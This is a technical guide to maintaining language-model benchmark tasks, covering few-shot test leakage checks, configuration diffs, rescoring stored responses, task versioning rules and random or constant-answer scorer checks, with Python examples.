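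FlexEval, a harness from the company SB Intuitions, compares contents instead of names. Its *FewShotGenerator* draws a set of examples and draws again if any of them has the same input as the current question. After three such draws in a row, it stops with an error that reports a data leak. This works well for keeping the current question out of its own examples, but it is a poor way to detect examples taken from the test set, because the error almost never appears. With five examples drawn from 1,000 test questions, the probability of three such draws in a row is 0.005³ for each question, or about 1 in 8,000 for a whole run. FlexEval also skips the comparison for fixed examples, where a contributor might have pasted in a test question by hand.

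### The check, step by step

The check needs the resolved configuration, the data and the rendered prompts, but no model. Later steps find overlaps that earlier ones miss.

1. **Find the rows on both sides.** The scored rows come from `test_split`, or from `validation_split` if that field is empty. For the demonstrations, the checker follows the harness's order: named split, `samples`, training, validation, test. It records the dataset, its revision and the number of rows for each side, and rejects the task if both sides turn out to be the same rows.
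2. **Compare row identifiers**, if the dataset has identifiers that are unique across splits.
3. **Compare hashes of normalised text.** A hash is a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts. Normalising removes differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation first.
4. **Search for near-duplicates** by counting shared word sequences.
5. **Scan every rendered prompt** for a second copy of its own question.

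The first step has to use resolved values. According to the documentation of the configuration class in lm-evaluation-harness, a `split` inside `fewshot_config` overrides `fewshot_split`, so a file can contain the line `fewshot_split: train` and still draw demonstrations from the test set. Split names can also be misleading for local files. If a contributor to the science task changes one path to `train: data/test.jsonl`, the two splits keep different names but contain the same questions. Comparing hashes of the data files reveals the duplication, and the hashes can be used in place of the revision when the data has no version history.

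The checker should also work out which rows can become demonstrations. Random sampling can pick any row in the split, the `first_n` sampler uses only the first five rows, and `fewshot_indices`, a field that lists row numbers, allows only the listed rows.

Identifiers can reveal a copied example even when its text has changed. For example, if a translated dataset keeps the identifiers of its source, they can link a Swahili test question to the same question in an English demonstration, a match that text matching would miss. Identifiers are useless if the rows in every split are numbered from zero, because then almost every row will appear to match.

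The third step for the science task could look like this:

```python
import hashlib, re, unicodedata

def normalise(text):
    text = unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", text).casefold()
    return " ".join(re.findall(r"\w+", text))

def key(row):
    parts = [normalise(row["question"])]
    parts += sorted(normalise(c) for c in row["choices"])
    return hashlib.sha256("\n".join(parts).encode()).hexdigest()

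test_keys = {key(row): i for i, row in enumerate(test_rows)}
copies = [(j, test_keys[key(row)])
          for j, row in enumerate(demo_rows) if key(row) in test_keys]
```

The key includes the options because many different questions have the same text, such as "Which of the following statements is correct?" Sorting the options ensures that a copy with reordered options still matches. The key leaves out the gold answer, so copies with a different gold answer also match.

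This normalisation suits English prose, but it drops symbols, which makes "5 + 3" and "5 − 3" identical, and it drops the vowel signs of Hindi. For mathematics, code or other scripts, the checker should keep symbols and marks and normalise only the spacing.

The last step works on the finished prompts and does not depend on any theory of how the harness picked the examples. It reuses the template object `prompt` from the rendering check:

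```python
for i, row in enumerate(test_rows):
    own = prompt.render(**row)
    assert prompts[i].count(own) == 1, i
```

The rendered question should occur once, at the end of its prompt. If it occurs twice, the prompt also includes it as a demonstration, with its answer. If it doesn't occur at all, the scan is searching for the wrong text, perhaps because a chat template changed the question. If the file gives the demonstrations a separate template, the scan has to search for the bare question text instead.

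The scan is only informative if it sees the prompts that the model will see. Three details of lm-evaluation-harness can get in the way:

- **The seed.** A task object built in a script has no fixed seed for its examples, so each run draws different ones. The standard configuration for a full run of lm-evaluation-harness uses 1234. The script should set the same seed and render the questions in the same order. An evaluator can also scan the prompts saved by the `log_samples` option after a real run.
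- **The chat format.** If the real run uses a chat template, the scan should too. The notes for version 0.4.12 by Sutawika and colleagues list a fix for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where the demonstrations' answers had ended up in the user's part of the conversation. That fault revealed no test answers, but it would show only in prompts rendered with the template.
- **The cache.** The harness can store finished prompts and reuse them, although it doesn't by default. It looks them up by task name, number of examples and a few run settings, but not by the demonstration split. A contributor could correct `fewshot_split: test` to `train` and still get the old prompts with the test questions in them. The check should rebuild the prompts every time, and so should the first run after a correction.

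### Near-duplicates, thresholds and false alarms

To compare two questions, a program can cut each into overlapping sequences of n words, called n-grams, and measure how many they share. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of n-grams in both texts divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The planet question shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. Its text, "Which planet has the shortest year", has four three-word sequences. The rewording with "in the solar system" has eight, and the two texts share two of them, so J = 2/10 = 0.2. The original also shares two sequences with "Which planet has the longest year", but that text has only four, so J = 2/6 = 0.33. The question with a different answer is therefore more similar to the original than the rewording with the same answer. A threshold of 0.5 would flag neither, and one low enough to catch the rewording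 would also flag the harmless question.

It is therefore better to sort pairs by similarity and have a person review the closest ones than to reject pairs by their similarity score. Showing the text of both gold answers helps the reviewer, since a demonstration whose answer is "Mars" doesn't give away "Mercury". Showing only the gold letters could mislead, because two copies of a question with reordered options may have different letters.

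Long sequences suit long passages because they rarely match by chance, but short questions may not contain any. The planet question has only six words, so a checker that compares eight-word sequences would silently skip it. The checker should count the questions that are too short to compare and use shorter sequences for them.

False alarms add up because there are so many pairs. With 1,000 test questions and 5,000 possible demonstrations, the program compares 5 million pairs, and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 still leaves 50 pairs to read. Most will match for a harmless reason, such as a stock phrase, a shared passage or an arithmetic exercise with different numbers. In tests like XNLI, several questions share a first sentence, so the program has to compare both sentences of each question together, as Ogunade did. If the task uses five fixed examples, there are only 5,000 pairs, and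 a reviewer can read the closest match for each example in a minute.

A computer can easily make 5 million direct comparisons. For much larger datasets, MinHash can approximate J, the Jaccard similarity between two texts' sets of n-grams. The program applies, say, 128 different hash functions to every n-gram in a text and keeps the smallest value from each function. For any one function, the probability that two texts have the same smallest value is J. The share of the 128 values that are equal therefore estimates J, with a standard error of at most √(0.25/128), or about 0.04.

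The saving comes from not comparing every pair. The program divides the 128 values into 32 groups of four and compares two texts only if they agree on at least one whole group, which happens with this probability:

P = 1 − (1 − J⁴)³²

Pairs with a similarity of 0.8 are almost certain to be compared. At 0.5, 87% of pairs are compared, but at 0.2, the similarity of the reworded planet question, only 5% are. Using 64 groups of two raises that 5% to 93% but also produces far more pairs to check. A project can choose its settings by planting faults, as it would for a schema checker. It rewords fifty test questions by hand, adds the reworded versions to the demonstrations and counts how many the search finds.

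Near-duplicates that a reviewer confirms should usually be removed from the demonstrations rather than the test set. Removing test questions would change what the score measures, while a train split of 5,000 still has plenty of examples after losing 20. Any method based on shared words will still miss translations and thorough rewordings.

### Why the score does not reveal the leak

A leak of test answers through demonstration examples usually won't produce a suspiciously high score. Suppose the harness draws k examples at random from all N test questions without excluding the current one. Each question then has a k/N chance of appearing solved in its own prompt. With five examples and 1,000 questions, that chance is 0.5%, so five questions are affected on average.

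A model with a true accuracy of a would have answered some of those five correctly anyway. Even if it always copies the answer when it sees it, the expected gain is

gain = (k/N) × (1 − a)

At 60% accuracy, this comes to 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. The standard error of the score, which describes the chance variation from having a limited number of questions, is √(a(1 − a)/N), or about 1.5 points. The leak is far too small to see. With 100 questions, the gain is ten times as large, but the standard error grows too:

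| Test questions | Share that see their own answer | Largest expected gain at 60% accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 2.0 points | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.2 points | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.02 points | 0.5 points |

The expected number of affected questions is k whatever the size of the test, so the model gains about two correct answers in every row of the table. With five examples and 60% accuracy, this gain would equal one standard error only if the test had about 17 questions.

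The standard error overstates the noise when the same model answers the same questions before and after a change, but new demonstrations also change some answers for reasons unrelated to the leak. Suppose they flip 5% of the answers, equally often in each direction. On 1,000 questions, the score then typically moves by √50, or about seven answers, which is 0.7 points and still more than three times the gain from the leak. On 100 questions, it typically moves by 2.2 points, about the same as the gain, so a single comparison still could not distinguish the gain from noise.

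The calculation covers only questions that appear in their own prompts. It puts no upper limit on the effect of seeing other test questions solved, which is hard to tell apart from the ordinary benefit of good examples.

The prompts are much better evidence of a leak than the score. In the science task without exclusion, scanning all 1,000 prompts has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one test question among its own demonstrations. Reading only the first ten has about a 5% chance. If the task uses `first_n`, however, the demonstrations are the first five test questions, so the leak is visible in the first prompt.

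## Comparing the old and new configuration and deciding on a version bump

The changed lines in a GitHub pull request are a poor guide to how an edit to task specifications affects the tests. One changed line can alter dozens of tests or none, and a test can change even when nobody has edited its file.

### What the text difference hides

In lm-evaluation-harness, MMLU's 57 subject files inherit their prompt template from a shared file. If a contributor edits the template, the pull request shows one changed line in one file, but all 57 tasks get new prompts. If the contributor also changes the version number in the shared file, the subjects that inherit it get the new number, but any subject that sets its own version keeps its old number despite the new prompt.

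A change to a harness default does not show up in the task file. For example, version 0.4.6 of the harness changed the default separator between question and answer for runs that use a chat template, the markup that a chat model expects around each turn. According to EleutherAI's *Chat Templates*, the separator in such runs is now empty instead of a space. Sutawika and colleagues list this change among the backwards incompatibilities in the notes for version 0.4.7.

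Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found another default in version 0.4.12. Whenever a run applies a chat template, the harness puts each demonstration example in its own conversation turn, even if the user did not request this. On 200 GSM8K questions, this layout lowered the score of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, from 57.5% to 51.5%.

An unpinned dataset can change without any edit to the task's configuration. If the dataset's owner corrects twelve gold answers, every later run uses the new answers under the old version number. Missing data can also force maintainers to change the test itself. MLE-Bench tests AI agents on machine-learning competitions, and in February 2026 the Inspect Evals maintainers dropped one of them because its data had become unavailable.

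The configuration text can also change without affecting the test. For example, adding `fewshot_delimiter: "\n\n"` to the science task has no effect because a blank line is already the default.

Documentation often doesn't fill these gaps. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks for nine settings each, such as the stop sequence and the extraction rule. They could not reproduce 44 of the 72 settings from the documentation alone. A reviewer usually has to get a setting's old value from the program.

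### Comparing configurations, data and prompts

The comparison starts by loading the task twice, once from the main branch and once from the proposal, and saving both resolved configurations. Each load should use the harness version that produces that branch's scores. If the proposal also upgrades the harness, a third load, with the old file and the new harness, separates the effects of the upgrade from those of the edit.

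A short function can turn each configuration into a flat list of fields:

```python
def flatten(value, path=""):
    if isinstance(value, (dict, list)) and value:
        pairs = value.items() if isinstance(value, dict) else enumerate(value)
        for key, item in pairs:
            yield from flatten(item, f"{path}/{key}")
    else:
        yield path, repr(value)

old, new = dict(flatten(old_config)), dict(flatten(new_config))
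for path in sorted(old.keys() | new.keys()):
    if old.get(path) != new.get(path):
        print(path, old.get(path), "->", new.get(path))
```

`repr` keeps the number 5 distinct from the text "5" and makes line breaks visible. It doesn't work for Python functions, whose printed form contains a memory address that changes with every run. The checker should first replace each function with its name and a hash of the script that contains it.

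Suppose a contributor to the science task wants more compact prompts and adds the line `fewshot_delimiter: "\n"`. The pull request shows one new line, but the comparison shows two changed fields:

| Field | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| `/fewshot_delimiter` | `'\n\n'` | `'\n'` |
| `/generation_kwargs/until/0` | `'\n\n'` | `'\n'` |

The second row is the more dangerous change. The separator is also the science task's stop sequence, so responses now end at the first line break, which can cut off a model before it finishes reasoning. Berriche and colleagues found this problem when they audited a set of benchmarks that included RedSage-Bench, which officially stops at a line break. Qwen3.6 was cut off during its reasoning and left no answer to score. Its score rose by 85.9 percentage points when they let it finish and removed the reasoning before extracting the answer.

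The checker next records the dataset revision and row count for both configurations. Equal row counts don't show that the data is unchanged, because correcting an answer key doesn't alter the count. The checker should therefore match questions by identifier or normalised text and compare the complete rows. Its report can then list added, removed and reworded questions, and those with a new gold answer.

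The demonstration split needs the same comparison. If a contributor inserts one row at the top of the train file, every later row moves down one place, so the same random seed picks different examples for nearly every prompt.

Finally, the checker renders prompts for a fixed set of questions under the old and new configurations, using the same seed and chat template. It should select the questions by identifier, because row numbers can shift. For the science task, it can render all 1,000 prompts, compare their hashes and show a reviewer the differences in two or three. This catches changes from every source, including a harness upgrade. Singh used the same test on public results from two models, pairing them only if the hashes of the full prompts matched.

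### Rescoring stored responses

If the prompts and generation settings are the same on both sides, any remaining change must lie in the scoring. The best way to measure it is to take responses that a model has already produced and score them under both versions. The difference for a set of N responses is

Δ = (1/N) × Σ ([f′(rᵢ) = g′ᵢ] − [f(rᵢ) = gᵢ])

where f and gᵢ are the old filter and gold answer, and f′ and g′ᵢ are the new ones. The responses rᵢ are identical in both terms, so Δ contains no noise from running the model again.

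Suppose a contributor adds `group_select: -1` to the science task's filter, which makes it take the last capital letter in a response instead of the first. On 1,000 stored responses, the old filter gives 712 correct answers and the new one 731. The net gain of 1.9 points comes from 27 answers that became correct and 8 that became wrong. One of the 27 is "A common mistake is Venus, but the answer is C", which the old filter read as A. One of the 8 is "C, because option A is farther from the Sun", which the new filter reads as A. A reviewer should read all 35, because the net gain doesn't show the new errors.

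Inspect, the harness behind Inspect Evals, has an `inspect score` command that scores a saved log without calling the evaluated model (UK AI Security Institute, *Scoring Workflow* documentation). By default, it uses the scorer declared when the evaluation ran, so a reviewer has to name the new one with `--scorer`. The default is still useful as a control, because if the old scorer does not reproduce the old score, something other than the proposed edit has changed.

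The command can keep old and new scores side by side in one log. In that mode, the new scorer uses its own metrics instead of the original run's, so the reviewer should compare the verdicts on individual questions as well as the averages. In lm-evaluation-harness, the `log_samples` option saves the responses, and a rescoring script should start from the raw text rather than the answers the old filter extracted.

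Some tests use a second model as a grader, and replacing the grader is also a scoring change. *CARE-MH* (2026), a study of mental health benchmarks, replaced outdated graders with newer models while keeping the graded responses the same, and nearly all the scores changed substantially. A reviewer can swap the grader in the same way using the options in UK AISI's *inspect score*. The grader's exact model name therefore belongs in the resolved configuration.

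The rule for unreadable answers can also change the score. On one task in the audit by Berriche and colleagues, the scorer could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses, and both were correct. The official rule left out unreadable responses, which gave a score of 100.0%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%.

### Changes that need new responses

Berriche and colleagues divide their nine settings by whether a change requires new responses. Existing responses can be rescored after a change to the extraction rule, the scoring rule, the treatment of invalid answers or the way scores are combined. A change to the prompt template, chat format, decoding method, token limit or stop sequences generally requires new responses, because these settings affect what the model writes. New or reworded questions generally require them too.

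Stop sequences and token limits are partial exceptions. A model generates text from left to right, so a stop sequence does not affect the text before it. A reviewer can simulate adding a stop sequence by cutting each stored response where the sequence first occurs, provided the log contains the full text, including any reasoning. Removing a stop sequence requires a new run, because the stored responses lack the text that would have followed it.

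Shortening a response also can't reproduce a failed request. SecEval, another benchmark in the audit, limits answers to five tokens, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, but the scorer counted stray letters in the error messages as answers and reported a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16, the model scored 81.4%.

Switching the science task from `generate_until` to `multiple_choice` also requires a new run, because the stored text does not contain the probability of each option. This one-word edit can change the score greatly. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, tested 12 models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 reasonable set-ups. gemma4-31b's score ranged from 31% to 89%, and four models each came first in at least one set-up.

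Parupudi also varied one choice at a time and measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly under every variant. That share averaged 60% when the order of the options varied, 40% when the prompt format varied, and 31% when the scoring method varied between generated and probability-based answers. The probability-based set-ups also used different prompts, so the 31% figure doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method.

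Generating new responses adds noise that rescoring avoids. When Singh moved the demonstration examples into separate turns, 30 of the 200 answers went from correct to wrong and 18 from wrong to correct. The score fell by 12/200, or 6 points, with a standard error of about √48/200, or 3.5 points. A rule requiring a new version only after a drop of two standard errors would have missed this change, although the change altered every prompt and nearly a quarter of the results.

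Showing that such a change is harmless takes even more data. Singh gives a formula for the number of questions needed to show that two scores lie within a margin m of each other. If p is the share of questions on which the results differ, the formula comes to about

n = 6.2 × p / m²

With p = 0.24 and a margin of 2 points, n is about 3,700 questions, and Singh describes such figures as lower bounds. GSM8K has only 1,319 test questions. For most prompt edits, a project therefore can't show that old and new scores are comparable, and it should raise the version because the prompt changed, regardless of the score.

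### A three-line change to a public leaderboard

The best documented case of a small edit changing published scores comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its MATH-Hard test has 1,324 difficult maths problems. Models had to give their answers in a fixed closing sentence copied from the demonstration examples. The scorer marked many correct answers wrong because models put them in a box instead, a common convention in mathematical typesetting. It also failed on sets, matrices and percentages, and did not accept 0.333333 for 1/3.

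Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the team replaced the scorer with Math-Verify by changing three lines of code, then re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted. On average, models gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points.

The average gain was 4.66 points, but gains varied widely between models. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because DeepSeek models typically put their answers in boxes. Some models gained nearly 90 points on the algebra problems. The top four places on the overall leaderboard stayed the same, but many other models rose by 200 places or more. Adding the average gain to an old score would therefore not convert it into a new one, so the team was right to re-evaluate every model.

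Singh gives a smaller example in which only the filter differs. The GSM8K task in lm-evaluation-harness comes with two filters, which score the same responses in the same run. On 1,000 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the strict filter gave 23.2% and the flexible one 56.6%. The model tended to write its final answer as "#### $18", and the strict filter does not accept the dollar sign. Switching a leaderboard from the strict filter to the flexible one would raise this model's score by 33 points with no change in its responses.

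Such jumps have happened before. In 2024, a contributor changed how the harness reads answers to MGSM, a multilingual set of school maths problems, and the score on the English version rose from 0 to 50%, according to EleutherAI's *Releases*.

The size of a scoring change depends on how a model formats its answers, so rescoring the responses of a single model can badly underestimate it. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) compares three scorers on identical responses from Qwen3-8B to the MATH-500 test:

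| Scorer | Original model | After training for shorter reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for a line beginning "Answer:" and compares text | 18.55% | 84.97% |
| Also accepts a boxed answer | 78.15% | 85.70% |
| Compares answers mathematically | 96.35% | 93.00% |

Training raised the model's score by 66 points under the first scorer but lowered it by 3 under the third. Training had changed the format of the answers. Switching from the first scorer to the third changes the trained model's score by 8 points and the original model's by 78, so a project that tested the switch only on the trained model would underestimate its effect. The stored responses should come from several model families, including at least one that reasons at length.

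### Two versioning schemes

Inspect Evals gives every task a two-part version, such as 3-D. *Task Versioning* calls the parts N and X. The number N rises when a change may make new results no longer comparable with earlier ones. The letter X advances when the task's interface changes, meaning the way users call it. New tasks start at 1-A, and neither part ever goes back, so a rise in N alone turns 1-C into 2-C, not 2-A. A change that affects both comparability and the interface turns 1-C into 2-D.

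Changing a prompt, dataset or scoring rule raises the version's number, N, so 3-D becomes 4-D. Renaming the parameter `max_toks` to `max_tokens` advances only the letter, X, to give 3-E, because old commands stop working but scores stay comparable. Adding an optional `shuffle` setting that is off by default also advances X, because although old commands still work, a command that uses `shuffle` would fail on an older version of the task.

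For example, the changelog in Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* shows that MLE-Bench went from 3-A to 4-B on 26 February 2026. The maintainers raised the time limit per sample to six minutes, which can improve scores and therefore affects N. They also made processor and memory limits configurable, which explains the new letter. The same update delayed downloading the data until a run needs it, which would not have required a new version by itself.

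lm-evaluation-harness uses a single number. Its documentation tells authors to raise it for any breaking change to the task's configuration and to describe the change in the task's README, but it does not define "breaking". A new prompt and a renamed task can both turn version 1.0 into 2.0, and somebody who finds both numbers in a table has to read the README to learn whether the scores are comparable. A project can separate the two by convention, using the digits before the point for comparability and those after it for the interface, as long as it puts the version in quotation marks.

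A package version is no substitute for a task version. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* classes a scorer fix as a patch, the smallest kind of release, even though the fix can make a task's old and new scores incomparable. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for evaluations graded by AI models, has the strictest rule. It treats scores from different software versions as mostly not comparable, so a table should combine scores only if their versions match exactly. This rule is safe, but it discards every earlier result at each release, even for tasks that have not changed.

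### Classifying common edits

As a rule of thumb, Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* recommends raising the version if a change could affect the results or the interface, so contributors don't have to prove an effect. The table applies this rule to edits that reviewers often see.

| Edit | Part that changes | Can stored responses show the effect on scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Typo in a README | None | There is none |
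| Typo in `description` in lm-evaluation-harness | N | No |
| New stop sequence | N | Yes, if the reviewer shortens the responses |
| Removed stop sequence | N | No |
| Five demonstration examples become none | N | No |
| Corrected answer key | N | Yes |
| New filter pattern | N | Yes |
| New grader model | N | Yes, by grading again |
| Renamed task | X | There is none |

Whether an edit needs a version bump depends more on the field than on the kind of edit. Fixing a typo in `description`, for example, needs no new version in Inspect Evals, where the field is a summary for human readers. In lm-evaluation-harness, `description` contains text that the harness puts at the start of every prompt, so the same fix changes the input to every model.

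A corrected answer key needs a new version so that readers can tell which scores used the wrong key, though contributors may object that the old scores were just wrong. If twelve gold letters change in the science task, a score can move by up to 1.2 points in either direction, and rescoring the stored responses gives the exact change for each model.

### A rule that a program can enforce

A rule of thumb depends on somebody remembering it. Inspect Evals prompts contributors with a question about versions in its pull request template, but a program can refuse the change outright. It computes a fingerprint of everything that affects the scores and rejects any proposal that changes the fingerprint without raising the version:

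```python
import hashlib, json

LABELS = {"task", "task_alias", "tag", "metadata"}
LOCATION = {"dataset_path", "dataset_name", "dataset_kwargs"}

def digest(value):
    text = json.dumps(value, sort_keys=True, ensure_ascii=False)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

def fingerprint(config, test_rows, demo_rows, prompts, results):
    kept = {k: v for k, v in config.items() if k not in LABELS | LOCATION}
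    return {"config": digest(kept),
            "data": digest([test_rows, demo_rows]),
            "prompts": digest(prompts),
            "results": digest(results)}

def check(old, new, old_version, new_version):
    changed = [part for part in old if old[part] != new[part]]
    if new_version < old_version:
        raise SystemExit("The version went down")
    if changed and new_version == old_version:
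        raise SystemExit(f"Changed without a new version: {changed}")
```

The four parts have separate hashes so that the error message can show the contributor which part changed. The configuration hash leaves out `metadata`, which contains the version, so changing only the version doesn't change the fingerprint. The program can therefore also detect the opposite mistake, a higher version with an unchanged fingerprint, and prompt the contributor for a reason.

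The data hash covers the rows. The gate should also record the dataset revision so that people can find the exact data later, but a changed revision alone is a weak reason to reject a proposal, because even a README edit creates a new revision. The configuration hash leaves out the data's location so that moving unchanged rows to another address does not force a new version.

The `results` argument is a list of ones and zeros from scoring a fixed set of stored responses. It catches changes in the harness's scoring code even when the configuration, data and prompts stay the same. Including the harness's version number would also catch these changes, but then every harness upgrade would force a new version of every task.

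To enforce the two-part scheme, the program needs a second fingerprint for the interface. In lm-evaluation-harness, it would cover the task name, its tags and the names of the reported metrics, since users' scripts rely on them. A change in the first fingerprint requires a higher N, and a change in the second requires a later letter.

The old fingerprint has to come from the main branch just before merging. Two contributors might both start from version 1, make different changes, and raise the version to 2. If the program compares both proposals with version 1, both pass, and two different tests share one version number. Comparing the second proposal with the updated main branch shows that the configuration has changed but the version number hasn't.

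When a dataset owner changes the data, no pull request triggers the check, so the project should store the fingerprint of each released version and recompute it every night. If the fingerprints differ, the maintainers can either pin the old data or adopt the new data and raise the version.

The rule will sometimes reject a harmless edit. If a contributor tidies a template without changing the prompts it produces, the configuration hash changes but the other three don't. A maintainer can then waive the version bump and record the reason, provided the comparison covered every row and every prompt setting the project supports.

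### Needless and missed bumps

Results from before and after an increase in N are not directly comparable. Inspect Evals describes two ways to get comparable results. An evaluator can rerun the older models on the new version, or install the old version and use it for new models. Both can be expensive, especially for tests in which agents work for hours. An evaluator cannot rerun models that a company has withdrawn, and the old version still has its faults. Tasks that share a changelog in Inspect Evals also share version increases, so a change to one task can raise N for another that has not changed.

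When a needed version bump is missed, scores from different tests share one label, and readers have no reason to suspect it. This can make comparisons between models less precise or even reverse them. *SafetyRepro* (2026) compared pairs of models on widely used alignment benchmarks and found that, on every benchmark it tested, the choice of configuration alone could change which model ranked as safer.

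Missed bumps are also harder to repair than unnecessary ones. After an unnecessary bump, maintainers can use matching fingerprints to confirm that the two versions are the same test, then rejoin the records. After a missed bump, someone has to notice the problem and work out which runs came before the change. Without saved configurations or prompts, this may be impossible, so raising the version is safer when the evidence is unclear.

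Maintainers can reduce the work that version bumps create by releasing several small changes under one new version. They can also store the raw responses from every run, as Berriche and colleagues recommend. If a change affects only the scoring, the project can then rescore those responses with little effort and publish every old result under the new version, including results for models that nobody can run any more.

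## Running random and constant answers through the scorer

Random and constant answers help test whether a scorer works accurately, because developers can calculate the correct scores for these answers in advance. Rescoring stored responses shows only how a change affects a score.

### Expected scores

If question i has mᵢ options, a random guess is correct with probability 1/mᵢ. The expected score on N questions is the mean of these probabilities:

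random baseline = (1/N) × Σ 1/mᵢ

Every question in the science task has four options, so its random baseline is 25%. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, prove that this value does not depend on how often each letter is correct.

The formula matters more when the number of options varies. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, but some have fewer, so the random baseline is above 10%. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) used 799 of these questions for testing. Of those, 670 have ten options and 4 have three, the fewest in the set. The random baseline for this set is between 10.3% and 12.5%, depending on how many options the other 125 questions have.

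A single random run rarely matches the expected score exactly. With pᵢ = 1/mᵢ, the standard deviation of the score is √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/N. For the science task, this is √187.5/1,000, or 1.37 percentage points. Three standard deviations on either side of 25% give a band from 20.9% to 29.1%. With a correct scorer, about 3 random runs in 1,000 fall outside this band.

For small tests, this band is too wide to reveal much. Averaging many runs narrows it, and 100 runs take only seconds:

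| Questions with four options | Band for one run | Band for the mean of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.0% to 38.0% | 23.7% to 26.3% |
| 1,000 | 20.9% to 29.1% | 24.6% to 25.4% |
| 10,000 | 23.7% to 26.3% | 24.9% to 25.1% |

A constant answer's score is the share of questions for which it is correct. In the science task, that is 22% for A, 24% for B, 26% for C and 28% for D, so the best constant baseline is 28%. Because these scores involve no randomness, the scorer has to reproduce them exactly.

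In the following code, `correct` stands for a function that sends a list of responses through the task's own filter and scorer and returns the number of correct answers:

```python
import random
from collections import Counter

share = Counter(gold)
for letter in "ABCD":
    assert correct([letter] * len(gold)) == share[letter], letter

rng = random.Random(0)
runs = [correct(rng.choices("ABCD", k=len(gold))) for _ in range(100)]
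mean = sum(runs) / len(runs) / len(gold)
assert abs(mean - 0.25) < 0.0041, mean
```

The list `gold` should come straight from the data file. If the script took it from the harness, an error in how the harness reads the answer key would affect both sides of the comparison, and the check would miss it. Because the seed is fixed, a check that passes once will keep passing unless something changes.

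### Scores outside the expected range

The table shows the expected scores for the science task under several constructed faults.

| State of the task | Random | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25% | 22% | 24% | 26% | 28% |
| The filter looks for `[ABC]` | 18% | 22% | 24% | 26% | 0% |
| The harness shifts every gold answer by one place | 18% | 0% | 22% | 24% | 26% |
| The filter looks for `[ABC]`, and the scorer leaves out unreadable answers | 24% | 22% | 24% | 26% | undefined |

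A random score below the band means that either the filter loses some correct guesses or some gold answers lie outside the allowed options, so no guess can match them. The second and third rows both give 18%, so the random baseline can't distinguish the two faults, but the constants can.

In the last row, the scorer drops every guess of D from both the correct answers and the total. Random answers then score 24%, well within the band for one run. The mean of 100 runs would reveal the fault, and so would answering D every time, because the scorer would have no answers left to average.

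A random score above the band means the scorer gives credit too easily. If it takes four responses per question and accepts any match, random answers score 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. Some tests score this way on purpose, in which case 68% is the expected value. A random score of 100% usually means the program is comparing the gold answers with themselves.

### Unshuffled options

Many datasets store the correct answer first, and the task shuffles the options when it loads the data. Suppose a contributor removes the shuffling while tidying the file. The correct answer is now A for every question. Random answers still score 25%, because a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right wherever the correct option is, but always answering A scores 100%. A real model would probably score very high too, since the answer to all five examples in its prompt is A.

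The code above would miss this fault because it compares constant A's score with the share of questions whose gold answer is A, and both are 100%. That comparison tests only the scorer, so to test the data, the project also has to compare the shares with those of the last accepted version or with a fixed limit. If the shuffling is even, each letter should be correct for about 25% of questions, give or take the same 4.1 points, so a limit of 29% suits a test with 1,000 questions. The science task passes, since D is correct for 28% of its questions.

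The same comparison detects a partly broken shuffle. If the shuffle never puts the correct option last, constant answers of A, B and C each score about 33% and a constant answer of D scores zero, while random answers stay at 25%.

Constanswers can't replace random answers in every task, however. If a model has to write out the text of an option, such as "Mercury", a fixed answer is rarely an option in more than a few questions, so constants score close to zero even when the scorer works. Random answers drawn from each question's own options still have a useful expected score.

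### When a high constant score is legitimate

The letters A to D are arbitrary positions, so a large imbalance between them is a defect. Labels such as "yes" or "neutral" mean the same thing in every question, and one of them may simply be more common in the material. Xu and Chen drew 200 questions from each of three tests with such labels:

| Test | Commonest answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage | yes | 61.5% |
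| Financial PhraseBank, the sentiment of financial news | neutral | 66% |
| Autocast, forecasting questions | no | 71% |

A high score for a constant answer is legitimate if the label has a fixed meaning, its share matches the source data, and the task's author did not intend to balance the classes. The author should still publish this score next to the models' scores, because it changes how to interpret them. The score to expect also depends on the metric. If "yes" is correct for 61.5% of questions, always answering "yes" scores 61.5% on accuracy but 76% on F1, which combines precision and recall for "yes". Balanced accuracy, the mean of the per-class accuracies, is 50% for any constant answer to a yes-or-no test.

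Xu and Chen show how easily people can misread a score without this comparison. They used a program to search for better prompts for Qwen3-14B on multiple-choice questions from LongevityBench, a test about ageing. Two searches raised the model's accuracy from 20.3% to 54.0% and 54.5%, barely above the 53.9% that the strongest constant answer scores. On the questions about ten-year survival, where "Yes" is correct 84% of the time, the new prompts led the model to answer "Yes" in 94.6% and 98.2% of its readable answers.

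For a later study, they fixed rules for this comparison before testing. They choose the constant from the data used in the search, because picking it from the test answers would give it an unfair advantage. They then calculate a confidence interval for the model's accuracy minus the constant's and compare it with a margin of 5 percentage points:

- **Above the constant:** the whole interval is above +5 points.
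- **At the constant:** the whole interval is between −5 and +5 points.
- **Below the constant:** the whole interval is below −5 points.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else.

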